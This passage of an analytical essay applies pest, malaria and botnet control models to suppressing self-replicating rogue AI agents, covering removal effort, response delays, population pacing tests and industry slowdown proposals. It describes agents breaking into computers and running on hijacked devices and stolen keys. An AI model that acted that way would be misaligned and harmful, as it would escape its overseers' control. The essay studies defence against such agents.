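Lamprey numbers in four lakes are now below target, so those populations did not pass a breakpoint beyond which the old effort no longer works. Lake Superior's numbers are falling but are still nearly three times the target.

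State of Michigan's *Stifling a sea lamprey comeback* (2026) puts the economic loss from the pause at nearly $270 million. That would have paid for at least 13 years of control, which costs $15 million to $20 million a year according to Smithsonian Magazine. Some effects were still appearing in October 2026, when Wisconsin's Natural Resources Board cut the lake trout harvest around Lake Superior's Apostle Islands by 15%, with the trout at their lowest level in three decades (The Daily News, *Lake Superior trout harvest cut as lamprey reduce population*).

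The pandemic rebound followed a cut in effort and can be explained without a rise in the growth rate r. An earlier rebound had both causes. Managers reduced their use of the main lampricide by 36% by 1999 because of costs and public concern about pesticides. *Advances in the use of lampricides to control sea lampreys* reports that the production of young lampreys was also increasing and no alternative method was effective enough to compensate. Lampreys and wounds on lake trout increased throughout the lakes.

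### Malaria and a returning botnet

Malaria provides a larger record. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, searched the literature for cases in which malaria increased for more than one season after control measures had reduced it. They found 75 such cases in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. The table lists the causes suggested in the original reports, often several for one resurgence.

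| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Greater potential for transmission | 44 | 59% |
| Resistance to drugs or insecticides | 24 | 32% |

Programmes most often weakened because they lacked money. In other cases, success led governments or donors to stop. Sri Lanka cut malaria from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963 and then ended its spraying campaign. Cases rose from 150 in 1964 to 538,000 in 1969, doubling about every five months on average. In Uganda, malaria also returned quickly after a spraying programme ended, but resuming the spraying restored control, according to *Resurgent and delayed malaria*.

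The 44 cases with greater potential for transmission are closer to a rise in r. For example, nearly a million people, many without immunity, moved into the Brazilian Amazon during the 1970s. In Swaziland, sugar plantations created better conditions for malaria and brought in workers who may have carried it. But most of the 44 also involved a weaker programme, since only seven of all 75 resurgences happened without one.

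The evidence for these causes is weak, because only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with a detailed analysis. Weaker programmes were still the most common cause among those 45, with 27. A rise in transmission potential may also be easier to overlook than a budget cut, because somebody has to measure it. The review is therefore strong evidence that suppressed populations return when effort falls, but it can't establish how often a steady effort fails because growth speeds up. The COVID-19 variants are better evidence of that kind of failure.

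Botnets can return as well. In January 2021, police forces from several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet that had infected more than 1.6 million computers. In April they used those servers to delete the malware from infected machines. Emotet reappeared in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version on computers it had already hijacked. By March 2022 security researchers had counted about 130,000 new infections.

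The police carried out one large removal of Emotet, and TrickBot afterwards supplied new arrivals, like fish from a neighbouring lake, so Emotet could return without a higher growth rate. A low count just after a takedown is therefore little evidence of whether defenders can hold the population down.

### Telling less effort from faster growth

A controller can distinguish these causes by recording effort, removals and additions separately. The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause alone.

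| Cause | Effort | Share removed per unit of effort | Additions per existing unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget or staff cuts | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Evasion or resistance | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| Overloaded staff | Unchanged | Falls as numbers rise | Unchanged |
| Faster growth | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |

Real failures often have several causes, but the same records show how much each contributes. Suppose a population of agents that was shrinking by 5% a week begins to grow by 3%. Additions have risen from 15% to 21% a week, and removals have fallen from 20% to 18% because the team lost a tenth of its working hours. The rise in additions accounts for six points of the eight-point change, and the lost hours account for two. If the team restored only the hours, the population would still grow by 1% a week.

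## Choosing between more removal, adaptive removal and slower growth

Once its hours were restored, the team in that example could stop the growth in several ways. It could remove more than 21% of the agents a week, which would raise the removal rate, m. It could increase its effort as the number of agents grew, so that m rose too. It could persuade owners to patch their machines until additions fell below 20%, which would lower the growth rate, r. Or AI companies could improve their models more slowly, which would lower g, the rate at which r rises.

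Doubling m holds the population down for as much extra time as halving r. If r doubles every eight months, either one adds eight months. After that, defenders have to double m or halve r again, and the second doubling of m takes twice as many extra analysts as the first.

More removal and patching differ in how fast the population changes afterwards. Suppose the removal rate m and the growth rate r are both 10% a week. Doubling m makes the population shrink by 10% a week, while halving r makes it shrink by only 5%. If r then rises fourfold, the population grows by 20% a week in the first case and by 10% in the second. More removal therefore shrinks the population faster, while patching leaves more time to react once growth exceeds removal. Patching also helps a team already working at full capacity, because it reduces the number of new agents the team has to deal with.

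### Threshold harvesting

Under threshold harvesting, crews count the population and remove everything above a set number. *Threshold harvesting as a conservation or exploitation strategy in population management* (Hilker and Liz, 2020) describes it as the opposite of a fixed quota. The share that crews remove rises as the population grows, whereas under a fixed quota it falls.

Suppose the town sets a threshold of 1,000 fish. At 20% growth, the crews remove 200 fish a year. At 40% they remove 400, and at 60% they remove 600. The lake is back at 1,000 fish after every harvest, however fast they breed, but the crews have to catch three times as many fish at 60% growth as at 20%. The town can use the rule to calculate how much more work it needs, but the rule doesn't reduce the effort of catching each fish.

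When the threshold is high, crews get some years off. Fishermen dislike closed seasons, but a town that pays its crews saves money. But in Hilker and Liz's simulations, crews had to work nearly every year once the threshold was below about 80% of carrying capacity, and most pest controllers would want a much lower threshold.

The rule also protects small populations, which helps a fishery but hinders pest eradication. Hilker and Liz simulated a boom-and-bust population whose counts were typically 59% off. Removing a fixed share almost always drove the population extinct, while threshold harvesting often let it survive because crews stop when they find few animals.

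The exception is a population with a breakpoint below which it dies out by itself. In one example, that breakpoint is about 5% of the unharvested size. A team suppressing cooperating agents could set its threshold just below such a breakpoint and stop removing agents once the population fell to that level, as long as no new agents arrived and no better AI model lowered the breakpoint.

All this depends on a recent and accurate count. If a survey finds only 60% of the fish, crews aiming to leave 1,000 will stop with about 1,670 left.

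### Hiring in response to growth

Most teams can't remove a whole surplus at once, so they adjust their effort gradually. Suppose the town wants to keep the population at 1,000 fish, and each crew adds 0.1 a year to the removal rate. Suppose also that r starts at 0.5 a year and doubles every year, although no real fish could grow that fast. The town needs five crews at the start and 160 after five years.

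Under a fixed-amount rule, the town hires one crew a year for every 100 fish above the target. Under a percentage rule, it expands its workforce at twice the percentage by which the fish exceed the target, so if there are 10% too many fish, the workforce grows at a rate of 20% a year. The table shows how far above the target the fish population would have to be for the town to hire fast enough to keep up, ignoring crowding.

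| Year | Crews needed | Excess under the fixed-amount rule | Excess under the percentage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 10 | 69% | 35% |
| 3 | 40 | 277% | 35% |
| 5 | 160 | 1,109% | 35% |

The fixed-amount rule falls behind because the number of crews the town has to add each year keeps doubling, so the excess has to double too. The percentage rule keeps up, with a steady excess equal to g divided by the response rate, here 0.69/2, or about 35%. A response rate of 4 a year would halve that excess.

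If the town responds only to the excess, the population averages about 35% above the target but never stops swinging around that level. Crews keep arriving until the fish are back at the target, by which time there are too many crews, and the population falls too far before it recovers. The town can damp these swings by also responding to growth directly, adding 1% more crews for every 1% that the population has grown. The population then settles about 35% above the target.

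Even under a perfect rule, the workforce has to double every year. When the money or the recruits run out, the town is back to a fixed removal effort.

### Why bounties fade

A bounty seems to adjust effort without any planning, because people earn more from fishing when there are more fish. Suppose that each year a fisherman spends $20,000 on boat, fuel and time, catches 10% of the fish in the lake, and receives $50 for each one. The fisherman breaks even when the lake holds 4,000 fish. More people fish when the population is above that number, and some quit when it is below, so the population settles near 4,000.

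Faster breeding doesn't change this number. At 20% growth, two fishermen catch 800 fish a year between them, and at 40% growth, four fishermen catch 1,600. As long as enough people are willing to fish, a bounty works better than a fixed payroll when the growth rate, r, rises.

It can't eliminate the fish, however. At 400 fish, the same fisherman would earn only $2,000 a year, so the town would have to offer $500 a fish to keep anyone fishing, and $50,000 a fish when four were left. The $500 bounty would cost the town no more per year once the population had settled, because the town would pay for a tenth as many fish. Problems arise if the town keeps the old price and takes the falling catch as a sign of success.

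Security companies that charge per takedown would have the same reason to stop looking when rogue agents became rare. A bounty also tempts people to breed the target, and copying an agent is much easier than breeding fish. Defenders trying to remove the last few agents would do better to pay for hours of searching, or for networks that a second team has checked.

### What delay does

Control engineers use two numbers to describe how close a system is to losing control, and some epidemiologists now apply both to outbreaks. The gain margin is the factor by which infections could increase before control is lost. The delay margin is how much later the response could come before control is lost.

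Suppose each rogue agent adds another every five days for as long as it runs, and defenders shut every agent down three days after it starts. Each agent then adds 0.6 others on average. The gain margin is 1.67, because agents could spread 67% faster before the population grew, and the delay margin is two days. If a better model lets agents spread twice as fast, each one adds 1.2 others in three days, so defenders would have to shut each agent down within two and a half days to stop the population from growing.

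Delay causes a different problem when a team sets its effort by old counts. Its crews are largest after the population has peaked, and still working hard when numbers are low. Suppose the team matches r when the population is on target, and changes its effort by 1% for every 1% that the latest count is off target. In this model, the population returns to its target only if r times the age of the count is below π/2 (about 1.57).

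With r at 2 a year, the counts can be up to 9.4 months old without causing lasting swings in the population, so a team with six-month-old counts has a delay margin of 3.4 months. If r doubles and the team doubles its basic effort to match, the limit falls to 4.7 months. Six-month-old counts are then too old, and the population swings about fortyfold between its lows and highs. Responding more strongly makes the swings worse, so the team needs to get newer counts before adding analysts.

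For AI agents, a provider could shorten the delay by letting software suspend suspicious accounts without waiting for staff, but the software would also suspend more innocent customers.

### The options for AI agents

| Measure | Term it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Faster takedown | Raises m | Effort has to keep growing with r |
| Patching | Lowers r | Agents find new flaws, and many owners patch late |
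| Identity checks and spending limits for computing | Lowers r and raises m | Agents on hijacked home devices avoid them |
| Smaller deployments | Keeps the population below a breakpoint | Covers only agents that companies run themselves |
| Slower capability growth | Lowers g | Rivals may not slow down, and defenders' tools may improve more slowly too |

Controls on access to computing are probably the best value among the first three, because they affect both growth and removal. Checking customers' identities makes it harder for agents to rent machines, and capping spending on each API key limits how many agents a stolen key can run. But a provider with lax checks would attract the agents that the others turned away.

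Crawley and Tanaka propose the fourth measure, which they call population pacing. A laboratory would enlarge groups of agents step by step in a controlled environment to estimate the breakpoint. It would keep its deployments below that size and repeat the estimate for each new generation of models. The tests, which they call ecological red teaming, would measure how the chance of a successful break-in rises with the size of the group. Laboratories would also have to find out how many agents the captured computers could run and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents.

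In the example with a breakpoint of about 463 agents, the success rate rises by 2 percentage points with each doubling of group size, from 10% for 16 agents to 18% for 256. A laboratory that measured the rate after each doubling could see that the next one, to 512 agents, would take it past the critical 20%.

Measuring the 18% figure to within two percentage points either way would be expensive, because the laboratory would need about 1,500 attempts, each with 256 agents. It also can't measure the loss rate in its own test environment, because that rate depends on defenders elsewhere. Population pacing is still worth doing, since a rough estimate is better than none, but pacing does nothing about agents that start from stolen keys or open-weight models.

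### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its model files. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to alignment and related work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January.

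Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to set a longer waiting period for every leading company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled these measures. Lifland (2026) gives the median results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

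| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect in this model partly because research continues during it. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low and calls the results for the longest waiting period highly uncertain. The figures suggest that delaying one training run can delay AI capabilities by a much shorter time, but they don't forecast r for rogue agents.

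In the harvest model, if the growth rate r stops rising for six weeks and then resumes rising at its old pace, a fixed removal effort holds the population down for six weeks longer. After that, the effort has to grow as fast as it would have without the pause. If the pause delays capabilities by only three days, defenders gain about three days.

A wait that applies to every generation lowers g. Suppose a new generation arrives every four months and doubles r each time, so r rises eightfold a year. If a two-week wait delayed each generation by the full two weeks, r would rise about 6.5-fold a year. In practice it would rise more, because researchers can keep using older models while they wait.

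Anthropic may also be slowing down from a faster pace than before. ABC News reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that doubled g, a margin that used to last a year would last six months, a far bigger change than any of these delays would make.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the measures far too small. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. Lifland is more positive about the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

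### The case against slowing down

Amodei rejects a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. By his account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a long delay by one company could give the lead to another.

Many people in the industry would like to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories wrote that these tools don't yet exist and that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI,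 xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call within a day, while two days before, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had come out against slowing down.

Competition also matters for rogue agents, because their growth rate, r, depends on which models they can get. If they run on open-weight models from companies that haven't slowed down, a delay at Anthropic barely changes r.

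Another objection is that defenders need better models as well. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI. Whether slowing down helps then depends on which side gains more from each improvement. Suppose, as before, that r rises as the time horizon to the power 0.5 and catchability, q, as the horizon to the power 0.4. If the horizon's doubling time lengthens from four months to eight, the effort defenders need rises by 11% a year instead of 23%. If the exponent for q is 0.6 instead, the same slowdown hurts defenders, because the effort they need falls by only 10% a year instead of 19%.

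Nobody has measured either exponent, so this objection can't settle the matter. It is a better argument for giving defenders early access than for letting everyone go faster. Suppose the horizon doubled every four months and q rose with its square root. Security teams that got each model three months before attackers did would then always be about 30% more effective than with simultaneous access, but this fixed gain would not replace growth in effort.

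### A worked decision

Suppose 5,000 rogue agents are running. Their growth rate, r, is 3% a day and doubles every eight months, while defenders remove 4.5% a day. If nothing changes, the defenders hold the population down for 4.7 months, and it falls to about 1,600 before it starts to grow again. They consider three options:

- More removal: they double their effort at once and keep it there.
- Adaptive removal: they raise effort in step with r, up to four times today's level.
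- Slower growth: AI companies slow down, so that r doubles every 16 months instead of every eight.

The table assumes that removal stays proportional to the population, that q is constant and that no new agents arrive from outside. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Effort holds for | Extra time | Lowest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.7 months | – | 1,600 |
| More removal | 12.7 months | 8 months | Below one after 5.4 months |
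| Adaptive removal | 20.7 months | 16 months | Below one after 11 months |
| Slower growth | 9.4 months | 4.7 months | 510 |

If the defenders can really stop new arrivals, they should double their effort now. That would eliminate the population in 5.4 months, half the time adaptive removal takes. It would also take less work in total, equal to about 11 months at today's level, compared with almost 19 for adaptive removal.

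If new agents keep arriving, elimination doesn't last, so how long each option keeps the population down matters more. Adaptive removal then works longest, and its total cost is about 36% lower than that of quadrupling the effort on the first day. But it works only if the team can hire fast enough and has recent counts of the agents.

Slower growth looks weakest because it multiplies the time the defenders' margin lasts, and they start with a small margin. If they also double their effort, the margin lasts 25 months, whereas adding the two separate gains to the original 4.7 months would give only about 17. By contrast, a six-week halt in the growth of r adds six weeks whether or not they have doubled their effort.
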